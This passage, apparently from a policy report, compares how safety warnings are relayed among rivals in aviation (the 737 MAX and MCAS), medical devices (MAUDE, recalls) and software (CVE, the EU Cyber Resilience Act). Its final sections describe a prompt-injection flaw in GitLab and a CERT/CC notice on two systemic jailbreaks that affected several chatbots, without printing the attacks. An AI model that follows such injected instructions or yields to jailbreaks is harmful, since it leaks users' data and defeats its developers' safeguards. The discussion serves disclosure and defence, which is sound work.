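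The directive correctly warned that a high reading from a single sensor could make the aircraft push its nose down repeatedly and perhaps hit the ground. It listed signs that pilots might see and told them to follow the existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser" (part of the tail moving without a command), but it left out several important things.

The directive did not mention MCAS. Most MAX pilots had never heard of the system, because Boeing had asked to leave it out of the pilots' manual in 2016 and the FAA had agreed. The FAA named MCAS in a draft and then deleted the reference. Stephen Dickson, who later became the agency's administrator, explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. This explanation has some merit, since a pilot in a dive needs to know what to do more than what the software is called, but the name was unfamiliar only because Boeing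 and the FAA had kept it out of the manual. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information.

The directive also required no training. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the signs it listed were not specific enough to identify an MCAS failure. She added that such a failure looked significantly different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which would slow their diagnosis. A crew could therefore have read the new page of the manual and still not recognised the problem in time.

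The directive's largest omission was that it required no change to the aircraft. MCAS still relied on one sensor and could still activate repeatedly. The FAA called the directive an interim action and replaced it in November 2020 with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, which required airlines to install new flight-control and display software, reroute wiring, test the sensors, complete a check flight and revise the manual again.

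### The estimate of 15 crashes

The FAA finished a TARAM analysis on 3 December 2018, almost four weeks after the emergency directive. FlightGlobal reports that the analysis predicted up to 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the flaw. Gizmodo reports that the expected number of deaths was 2,920.9. That is nearly a thousand times the guideline of three in the 2025 draft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying and later said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 MAX crash* (2019).

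On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa after MCAS again responded to a faulty sensor reading, and all 157 people on board died. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA would normally have led, because the MAX was designed in the United States, but it didn't ground the plane until 13 March.

The prediction of 15 crashes implied only a small short-term risk, because it covered thousands of aircraft over several decades and only a few hundred were flying in December. If each aircraft lasts 30 years, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. With about 350 aircraft flying, the chance of another crash in the four months after the directive was about 1%. Boeing was also telling pilots in late November that it would finish a software fix in perhaps six weeks. An official who trusted these numbers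 might reasonably have thought that the MAX could keep flying until the fix was ready.

Even so, a 1% chance of a crash that kills about 195 people means roughly two expected deaths, which exceeds the limit of one that the 2025 draft sets for preventing a second catastrophic accident.

The larger problem was that the estimate was probably much too low. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The formula multiplies its inputs, so if 10 crews in 100 failed instead of one, the prediction would rise from 15 crashes to 150, and the chance of a crash in those four months from about 1% to about 12%.

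The FAA was also slow to examine MCAS itself. It began its first detailed analysis in January 2019 and had not finished when the second aircraft crashed. In February its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and blamed poor performance by the pilots. This was a strange view, because the FAA had issued a directive after that crash, having found that the same condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the type.

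The MAX was supposed to have an alert for when its two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in August 2017 that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, but also withheld this from the FAA and airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, so the fault may well not have been on the list of failures that manufacturers must report.

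### The door plug

The FAA reacted very differently after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. The panel was a *door plug*, which fills the space for an exit that some airlines do not need. Nobody died. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug until airlines had inspected them. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure that let them return to service.

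The FAA had presumably become more cautious after the criticism of its response to Lion Air, but the door plug was also an easier case for grounding. In 2018 the FAA believed that pilots could prevent a crash by following a procedure, but no procedure could keep a loose panel attached. Mechanics could also check a door plug in hours, so a grounding would probably be short, whereas grounding the MAX in 2018 would have meant waiting for new software with no firm completion date.

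The FAA did not need to know the cause before it acted in 2024. Investigators later found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory, which was a manufacturing error rather than a design fault. The type design still helped the FAA decide which aircraft to ground, because any aircraft with the same plug might have the same bolts missing. By contrast, the 2018 directive was adequate only if the FAA was right about how pilots would respond.

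### What reaches rival manufacturers

An airworthiness directive applies to the users of a particular design. The MAX directive applied to every US airline that flew the aircraft, but it placed no duty on Airbus or any other manufacturer. The FAA draft handbook notes that safety issues and their fixes normally concern one model or part of one model. A directive on one Boeing model may therefore not cover another. On 21 January 2024 the FAA recommended that airlines also inspect the door plugs on the 737-900ER, an older model with the same plug design, but it did so through a safety alert, which airlines could legally ignore.

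A single directive can apply to aircraft from several manufacturers when they buy the same part. The FAA can issue one for an engine, propeller or appliance, and it then applies wherever airlines have installed that product. Such a directive covers a shared design but not a shared practice or way of thinking.

The MAX shows why that is a serious gap. Other manufacturers' aircraft did not have MCAS, so a directive about it would have been no use to them. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, without considering how several simultaneous alarms would distract them. Other manufacturers could easily have made similar assumptions about entirely different systems, so their aircraft could have failed for the same reason without sharing the same part.

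That kind of lesson reaches rivals mainly through accident investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents independently of the FAA, criticised Boeing's assumption in September 2019. It recommended that the FAA have the makers of other large aircraft re-examine their own safety assessments for the same weakness. The board publishes its reports, so a rival's engineers can read them without waiting for the FAA, though neither the FAA nor the manufacturers have to do what it recommends. (A later section covers studies of whether airlines learn from each other's accidents.)

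Regulators also issue bulletins about problems that don't justify a directive. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive* mentions the European version, the Safety Information Bulletin. Like the NRC's information notices, these bulletins don't require anyone to act.

The FAA generally has to change its certification rules to bind rival manufacturers. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) did this for large aircraft by standardising how manufacturers assess the safety of flight controls, engines and other systems. The FAA adopted the rule partly to reduce the risk of accidents like those that had already happened in service. It took effect in September 2024, almost six years after the Lion Air crash, and applies mainly to new designs. Work on it had started long before the MAX, so the delay was not simply a slow response to one accident. But a rival that had made the same mistaken assumption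 in an aircraft already flying could have gone all that time without a legal duty to look for it.

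## Medical devices: adverse-event databases and safety alerts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relays most failures by publishing the reports it receives in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Doctors, researchers and rival manufacturers can search it. A company can therefore read about failures in designs other than its own, which an airworthiness directive rarely covers, but it has to look for them itself.

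Chen (2026) counts 14.4 million adverse-event reports from 2020 to 2025, or nearly 10,000 every working day. More than half concern continuous glucose monitors and insulin pumps, largely because a few manufacturers of these devices file so many reports.

### Who has to report

The reporting rules are in 21 CFR Part 803, and FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises them. Each deadline runs from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event.

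| Reporter | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs a remedy to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
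| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A "dangerous malfunction" here is one that would likely cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The rules therefore cover many near misses, and malfunctions make up most of the database.

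Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions to anyone, and they normally report injuries only to the manufacturer, which must then tell the FDA. As a result, manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Nearly everything that rivals and doctors can read there about a device therefore comes from the company with the most to lose. That company in turn depends on hospitals, which often fail to recognise harm to their own patients, as the inspector general's figures showed.

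### From a report to a recall

Publishing a report in MAUDE doesn't mean the FDA has found a problem. FDA staff look for patterns in the reports and can ask the manufacturer for more information or inspect its factory. If they become concerned, the agency can issue a *safety communication*, which tells doctors and patients about a risk and what to do about it. A safety communication can cover a whole type of device, including products from several manufacturers.

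A *recall* usually starts with the manufacturer. It doesn't always mean sending the device back, since the company may instead repair it on site or change the instructions. The FDA then puts the recall into one of three classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
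- Class III: the device is unlikely to cause any harm.

(Confusingly, the FDA's classes for devices themselves run the other way, and class III devices are the riskiest.)

Classification takes time, and the FDA used to wait for it before telling the public. In November 2024 it began piloting *early alerts*, which it issues before deciding whether a company's action counts as a recall, and which describe what the company is removing or correcting. According to the FDA's *What is an Early Alert?*, the agency has issued them since 29 September 2025 for potentially high-risk removals and corrections of all types of device. Early alerts can warn the public sooner, but only once the manufacturer has acted.

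The FDA can order a recall but almost never does. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, by CEPR, a think tank critical of the agency, counts four ordered recalls since 1990, compared with 3,934 recalls of all kinds from 2020 to 2024. A company may recall a device "voluntarily" because it expects an order, so the low count doesn't prove that the FDA is weak. Still, the manufacturer usually controls when the process starts.

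Recall totals are also easy to misread. Capsul News' *Milestone Monday* (2026) found that a reported 28% jump in FDA recall records was only a 2.5% increase in distinct recall events, and that the number of the most serious recalls fell. Most of the gap between the two percentages came from two companies, Medline and Olympus, and from the way companies file recalls of kits that contain many products.

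*Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a JAMA study of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade. More than a third had a serious recall, and the researchers found no consistent features that would have identified these devices in advance. If regulators can't predict which devices will fail, they have to rely more on reports about devices already in use.

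A recall places no duty on companies that make similar devices, and Part 803, the US reporting rule, doesn't require anyone to read other companies' reports. The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes somewhat further by requiring a manufacturer's plan for monitoring its own product to cover public information about similar devices.

### Why more reports don't mean a worse device

MAUDE has no count of how many devices are in use or how often people use them. It also misses an unknown share of failures. Ignoring duplicates, the number of reports on a device is:

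Reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Take two infusion pumps, with invented numbers:

| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures per 1,000 uses | 1 | 5 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of failures reported | 80% | 20% |
| Reports in MAUDE | 800 | 100 |

Pump A has eight times as many reports as pump B, but pump B fails five times as often. Sales figures would only partly correct for this, because even exact data on how often hospitals used each pump would give 0.8 reports per 1,000 uses for A and 1.0 for B, making them look about equally reliable. Comparing their true failure rates also requires knowing what share of each pump's failures is reported, which nobody knows.

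Duplicates complicate the count further, because a hospital, an importer and a manufacturer may all report the same death. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found two reports labelled as deaths among those it examined. Both concerned users of a blood glucose monitor, and the relatives who reported the deaths didn't blame the monitor.

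These weaknesses matter less for passing on warnings than for comparing devices. An engineer who reads a detailed account of a battery catching fire can check a similar battery without knowing how many devices are in use. For this purpose the description matters more than the number of reports, but many of the descriptions are poor. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, the fourth most common problem code in reports from May to September 2026 was "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem", with 67,215 entries.

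The FDA has been making the reports easier to search. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for all the products it regulates, and announced that AEMS would replace MAUDE in May. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), device reports should appear in nearly real time and reach back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers only the last decade. Reporting duties stay the same, so AEMS should help readers find reports sooner but won't supply facts that manufacturers left out.

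### The reports outside the database

Until 2019 the FDA kept many reports out of MAUDE. Under a programme called *alternative summary reporting*, it let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that more than a million reports, spanning about 15 years, were in a database that only the FDA could open. Manufacturers reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. Outsiders could file a freedom of information request, but a reply could take up to two years.

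Surgical staplers were among the devices affected. For 2016, the public database, MAUDE, held 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. A surgeon whose stapler had jammed could search MAUDE and reasonably conclude that jams were rare.

The FDA said the programme made reviewing reports more efficient without reducing quality. That may have been true for its own reviewers, who could see both databases, and summarising thousands of reports about a failure that everyone already understands can be sensible. But publishing reports is also meant to let people outside the regulator spot what it misses, and they couldn't see these reports.

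The FDA ended the programme in 2019. It had already started another, which lets eligible manufacturers file quarterly summaries of malfunctions for the public database. According to a BMJ study described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), the FDA also kept allowing other summary reports under exemptions that it never made public.

The researchers found that 57% of these summary reports described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 38%, the manufacturer had selected "insufficient information" as the device problem. Nearly 12,000 events were also missing from the counts because 11% of the reports listed a single event when they covered several. So although the reports were now public, an engineer at another company could have learned very little from many of them.

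### Late reports

Another BMJ study measured how long manufacturers took to report adverse events. US researchers examined 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

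| Time from awareness to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, definitely missed the deadline. The press release's opening figure of over 1.2 million is wrong because it includes reports with missing or invalid dates. Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months, which is longer than the NRC took to issue its bulletin after Byron. They included 1,004 reports of deaths.

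Manufacturers filed reports late more often for the riskiest devices. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for class III devices, compared with 6.9% for class I. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. The FDA could therefore greatly reduce late reporting by dealing with a few companies, and most manufacturers evidently can meet the deadline.

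MedTech Dive lists BD, Medtronic, Dentsply, Abbott and Boston Scientific as the companies with the most late reports. BD replied that after an inspection in March 2020 it had reviewed 2 million service records, some from 2018, and that its reports came from this review rather than from customer complaints it had held back. If so, BD's late reports partly reflect a belated effort to be thorough, and a company that never checked its old records would look better in the study. Other users of the pumps still went without the information until BD reported it.

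### Duodenoscopes

A *duodenoscope* is a flexible tube that doctors pass down a patient's throat to treat blocked bile and pancreatic ducts. Hospitals clean it and reuse it on other patients, but a small mechanism at the tip could trap bacteria even when staff followed the manufacturer's cleaning instructions. *Preventable Tragedies* (2016), a report by Democratic staff of the US Senate's health committee, linked the scopes to at least 25 incidents between 2012 and 2015, in which at least 250 people worldwide caught antibiotic-resistant infections.

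Olympus, the leading manufacturer, learned of an outbreak at a Dutch hospital in 2012. It warned European customers in January 2013 but did not send that warning to American hospitals. US disease-control officials told the FDA about a possible link in September 2013, and the FDA issued a safety communication 17 months later, in February 2015. In 2018 an Olympus subsidiary pleaded guilty to charges over its failure to file required reports about infections.

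The FDA had some reason to be careful. The procedure can save lives, doctors had no obvious substitute for the scopes, and investigators first had to consider whether individual hospitals had cleaned them badly. But hospitals could have acted on a provisional warning in 2013, for example by testing scopes for bacteria before reusing them. Olympus, Pentax and Fujifilm all sold scopes with a similar mechanism, so a warning about the mechanism would have been useful to all their customers.

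The FDA's current early alerts might not have helped much, because the agency issues one when a company removes or corrects a device, and Olympus had not yet done either in the United States.

### Devices based on recalled devices

Most devices that need FDA review before sale reach the US market through the *510(k) pathway*. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one that can already be sold legally, called the *predicate*, and usually doesn't have to show from scratch that the device is safe. The new device can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

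A company can normally cite a device as a predicate even if the device's manufacturer has recalled it. The law rules out predicates that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to violate certain requirements, but the FDA hardly ever orders a recall. The FDA can therefore clear a device that repeats a flaw in another company's device.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) found that devices were about six times as likely to have a Class I recall if their predicates had had one. One explanation is an inherited design flaw. Another is that companies often cite their own earlier models as predicates, so the two devices may share a factory or a careless engineering team.

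A recall of a predicate device is a good reason to examine the devices descended from it. The FDA is well placed to do this because clearance documents generally name the predicate. Unlike an aircraft's type design, a chain of predicates can link products from competing companies. The FDA could use these records to send each recall notice to the makers of descendant devices, who would otherwise have to find the notice themselves.

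### What MAUDE has captured about AI

AI-enabled devices have generated very few reports. Babic and colleagues linked 823 such devices, all cleared through the 510(k) pathway, to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports concerned two products: a laboratory system that sometimes misidentified microbes, and the blood glucose monitor from the two death reports. The researchers say fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown, the four most-reported product types account for only 82%. They warn against concluding that these products are unsafe, since the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

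Reports on software that is a medical device in its own right were even rarer in earlier data. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 such reports among 5.1 million from 2015 to 2019.

The recall data suggest that MAUDE misses many problems, although the small number of reports could also mean that the devices rarely fail. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, searching MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries.

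| Where the researchers found a report or notice | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Companies recalled devices with a MAUDE report more often than those without one (27% versus 3%), but the researchers found no MAUDE report for 29 of the 43 recalled devices. In some of these cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault in its own tests and recalled the device before it hurt anyone. The researchers may also have missed some reports because they matched them by company and product name. The totals don't show how often a report came before the recall and could have served as an early warning.

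European notices identified seven recalled devices that MAUDE, the American database, did not. A company or regulator that searched only MAUDE would have missed warnings already public in Europe.

MAUDE reports on AI devices also tend to be less complete than others. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of them lacked the date of the event, compared with 22% across all devices. The location was missing from every AI report. Location matters because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another whose patients differ from those in its training data. Without the location, another manufacturer would struggle to tell whether its own model had the same weakness.

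Regulators need good reports on how AI medical devices perform in use, because companies have seldom tested whether the devices help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that only three of the AI devices authorised by December 2025 had been studied for patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

A fuller form would still miss some failures. The FDA's categories of malfunction, injury and death suit a device that breaks at a particular moment. But an AI model can gradually become less accurate as a hospital's patients change, or perform worse for one racial group while its overall accuracy stays high. Each wrong answer may look like an ordinary mistake, so nobody has a single event to report. To find such a failure, a hospital or manufacturer would have to compare many of the model's answers with what later happened to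 the patients.

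## Software flaws: CVE records and government advisories

A warning about a software flaw can help attackers as well as defenders. Rival manufacturers can read about a cracked aircraft part without endangering anyone, but a detailed description of an unrepaired software flaw can show criminals how to break in. Security specialists therefore usually tell the companies that can repair the flaw, then wait for a fix before telling everyone else. They call this *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

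The first report also often comes from an outsider. Independent researchers, customers and competitors all look for *vulnerabilities*, which are weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit. They may find and publish a flaw that the company already knows about, so a software company has less control than a medical device manufacturer over what others learn.

### From a private report to a patch deadline

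The finder normally reports the flaw privately to the supplier. If the flaw affects many suppliers, or the supplier doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, to contact the affected companies. The companies then prepare a fix under an *embargo*, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret.

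A *CVE record* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public entry that gives one vulnerability a unique number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program lets many organisations assign the numbers, including software companies, researchers and national response teams. The programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first opportunity to the organisation with the most appropriate remit, often the supplier. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a more senior body in the programme decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, that body has another 72 hours to get someone else to assign the number. A supplier can therefore delay the record of a public flaw by a few days, but can't easily block it.

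The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies each record into its National Vulnerability Database. NIST has traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies use these to check whether they have the flawed software and how urgently they need to fix it.

The last step, after the private notice to the supplier and the public record, is a government warning. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes advisories and keeps a catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that attackers are already using. A 2021 CISA directive ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, by default within two weeks for recent flaws. Private companies can ignore the deadline, but many use the list to decide what to fix first.

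### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors that let a malicious program read sensitive data from memory. Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft later answered questions from Congress about how they handled the disclosure, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
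|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google's researchers tell Intel and a few other companies |
| Late December 2017 | The security team of FreeBSD, a free operating system |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, CERT/CC and US-CERT, the federal government's response team |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned end of the embargo |

Fewer than ten companies were in the original group, according to the lawmakers' letter that Defense Daily quotes. Google's report gave Intel 90 days to fix the problem before the public heard about it. That period would have expired by the end of September, but the companies agreed to keep the embargo until January. IT Pro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports that Intel told US-CERT only on 3 January. By then the news had leaked, almost a week early, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

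The early leak hurt the companies that had heard about the flaws last. FreeBSD couldn't estimate when its patches would be ready, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, told its customers that Intel's embargo had kept it from fully understanding the possible impact. CERT/CC, whose job includes warning the industry about such flaws, learned of these flaws when the public websites appeared.

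Keeping the group small made a leak less likely. If each company independently had a 1% chance of leaking the secret (an invented figure), an embargo among 10 companies would hold 90% of the time, but one among 100 would hold only 37% of the time. This risk might justify leaving out most cloud providers until a fix was close. It is a much weaker reason for leaving out CERT/CC, a single organisation with experience of keeping such secrets, which might have noticed that FreeBSD needed more time.

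The chairs of two congressional committees later wrote to CERT/CC about the episode, arguing that late notice increases the risk for companies that need to test patches extensively before using them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*. But a coordinator can only pass on what it is told, and in this case the companies with the information chose not to involve one.

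### Too many flaws to process

In April 2025 the CVE Program nearly lost its funding. MITRE, the non-profit that runs it under a US government contract, warned that the contract would expire the next day. CISA then extended the contract for 11 months. Companies around the world use CVE numbers, so a lapse could have disrupted warnings outside the US too.

The National Vulnerability Database can't keep up with the CVE records submitted to it. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025, and NIST doesn't expect the growth to stop soon.

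On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. It now prioritises known exploited vulnerabilities, software that the federal government uses, and "critical software" such as programs with special privileges or control over networks. AlgeriaTech reports that NIST aims to add details to records of known exploited vulnerabilities within one business day. Other records still appear in the database, labelled "lowest priority". NIST moved the backlog from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number had already supplied one.

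This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it gives less help with flaws that nobody has exploited yet, the software equivalent of near misses. Some of these flaws will be in products outside NIST's priority groups, and companies that use those products may have to work out for themselves whether they are exposed.

AI is adding to the work of handling flaw reports. More than 700 people registered for a forum on AI-found flaws in July 2026, and the CVE Program (2026) summarises what they reported. Volunteers who maintain free software were receiving more reports, including duplicates and false alarms, and some AI-written reports were so long that real flaws were harder to spot. AI tools were also finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it was unclear who should assign a CVE number. Suppliers with too many reports to check could delay everyone else, because the organisations that assign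 numbers as a last resort rely on suppliers' knowledge of their own products.

Some speakers objected to the idea of a crisis. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list partly means that people are finding and documenting flaws they used to miss. Only a small share of these flaws need urgent action. This is a good argument against treating the CVE count as a measure of danger. But to issue warnings, somebody still has to pick out the urgent ones, and participants said their workloads were already hard to sustain.

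The programme has responded by giving AI companies some of the work. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for six months. A human must check each finding, and the company must warn the supplier before making a medium- or high-severity flaw public. If the supplier has no numbering authority of its own, the AI company can assign a number and publish the record after 72 hours, unless someone else has done so.

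### The EU's duty to pass reports on

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a relay by law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of "products with digital elements", broadly software and connected devices, have had to report two kinds of event. One is a vulnerability that a malicious actor has already exploited. The other is an incident that severely affects the security of a product. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it runs the reporting platform.)

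Suppose a French company sells a product in France, Germany and Spain, and attackers exploit a flaw in it. The company reports the flaw to the French national response team, and ENISA normally sees the report at the same time. The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) then requires the French team to pass the report to the German and Spanish teams "without delay".

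The French team can delay passing the report on in exceptional circumstances if it has good cybersecurity reasons, for example because the manufacturer expects to have a fix shortly and spreading the details would do more harm than good. It must immediately tell ENISA the reason for the delay and when it expects to share the report. In rarer cases, the manufacturer can ask that even ENISA see only an outline at first, for instance if attackers have exploited the flaw in just one country. If ENISA sees a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend full release but can't order it.

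This is the clearest duty to pass information on among the relays described so far. The teams share a report by default, and a team that holds one back has to give a reason and a date. The first team sends the report wherever the manufacturer sells the product, without having to judge whether the problem is general. The NRC failed to make that judgment correctly with the lost-phase reports of 2006.

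That rule works because it covers only the same product. Article 16 does not require anyone to tell a competitor whose product might have a similar flaw. National teams can warn the public if necessary. Once a fix is available, and if the manufacturer agrees, ENISA adds publicly known flaws to a European database. A competitor could learn from the warning or the database, but only if it noticed the similarity to its own product.

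The European Union's Act is also meant to balance learning against punishment. The national teams give enforcement authorities the information they need, but under Chapter 2, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. Companies will eventually be able to report near misses voluntarily, although ENISA's platform did not yet accept such reports in October 2026.

An AI model's harmful behaviour may fall outside both of the Act's compulsory reporting categories. If no attacker has exploited a vulnerability and the product's security is intact, the manufacturer does not have to report the behaviour under these rules, however harmful it was.

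### Ordinary bugs in AI software

Many flaws in AI products fit the CVE system well. CIRCL lists one in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, that let an attacker extract private information through *prompt injection*, or hiding instructions in text that a language model reads. The record includes the affected versions, so customers can check whether they use one and install a newer version. CERT/CC published a similar notice about flaws in PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training AI models, that affect versions 2.4.0 and earlier.

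The CVE rules don't allow anyone to refuse a CVE number only because the product uses AI. But the programme took some time to settle what should count as a flaw in such a product. In January 2025 a working group was still drafting a position, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October record that the group had drafted a playbook and thought most problems arose in the applications built around AI models, not in the models themselves.

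The chip company NVIDIA goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, arguing that a CVE number should identify a specific flaw that someone can fix. Getting a model to produce forbidden content exploits a general property of such models, so a number for one model would only record a weakness they all share. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has sabotaged by tampering with its training data, because users can identify and avoid that particular copy.

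NVIDIA is right that a record is of little use to a customer who can't act on it. But the company reads the CVE definition more narrowly than it is written. The definition also covers behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer's rules about what its model must refuse might count as such a policy. The CVE rules leave this to judgement, and the developer often gets to decide first.

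OpenAI (2025) has used that freedom to exclude *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) from its CVE policy and direct them to separate channels. It also generally won't assign a CVE number to a flaw on its own servers. This makes sense for ChatGPT's users, who have nothing to install when OpenAI fixes such a flaw, but another developer with the same weakness could have learned from the record.

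Even if a flaw gets a CVE number, the record might not connect the two companies. Under the CVE rules, products share a number if they contain the same vulnerable code, but normally need separate numbers if they don't, so eight chatbots with the same weakness could have eight records. MITRE keeps a separate list that groups flaws by type, which is closer to recording a common cause. But MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contained only four entries in April 2026, and MITRE said it was still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. A developer that knows only which attack worked on a rival's model wouldn't know which weakness to look for in its own, just as a nuclear plant that had heard only about the humid pump room wouldn't know to check for an unsealed cabinet.

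### One weakness in many chatbots

CERT/CC has tried to relay a warning about model behaviour at least once. Two researchers each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists when CERT/CC notified the companies.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication on 25 April 2025 | Published reply |
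|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft's Copilot is also on the list of affected products, but CERT/CC gives no date for notifying Microsoft.

In this case, a warning passed between competitors about a weakness their products shared, even though the products weren't built from the same code. This rarely happens in the aviation and medical device systems. (A later section examines how often AI models share weaknesses.) It happened here because outside researchers had tested several chatbots and could see that the problem was general. A developer that found the same jailbreak in its own model would not have known this without testing its rivals' models or telling someone who could test them.

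The warning's effect is less clear. CERT/CC reported that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but it published a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC's notice gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", but also lists it among the affected companies. The other six companies have the status "Unknown". CERT/CC has no power to make AI companies respond, whereas the NRC could require every plant to answer its Byron bulletin.

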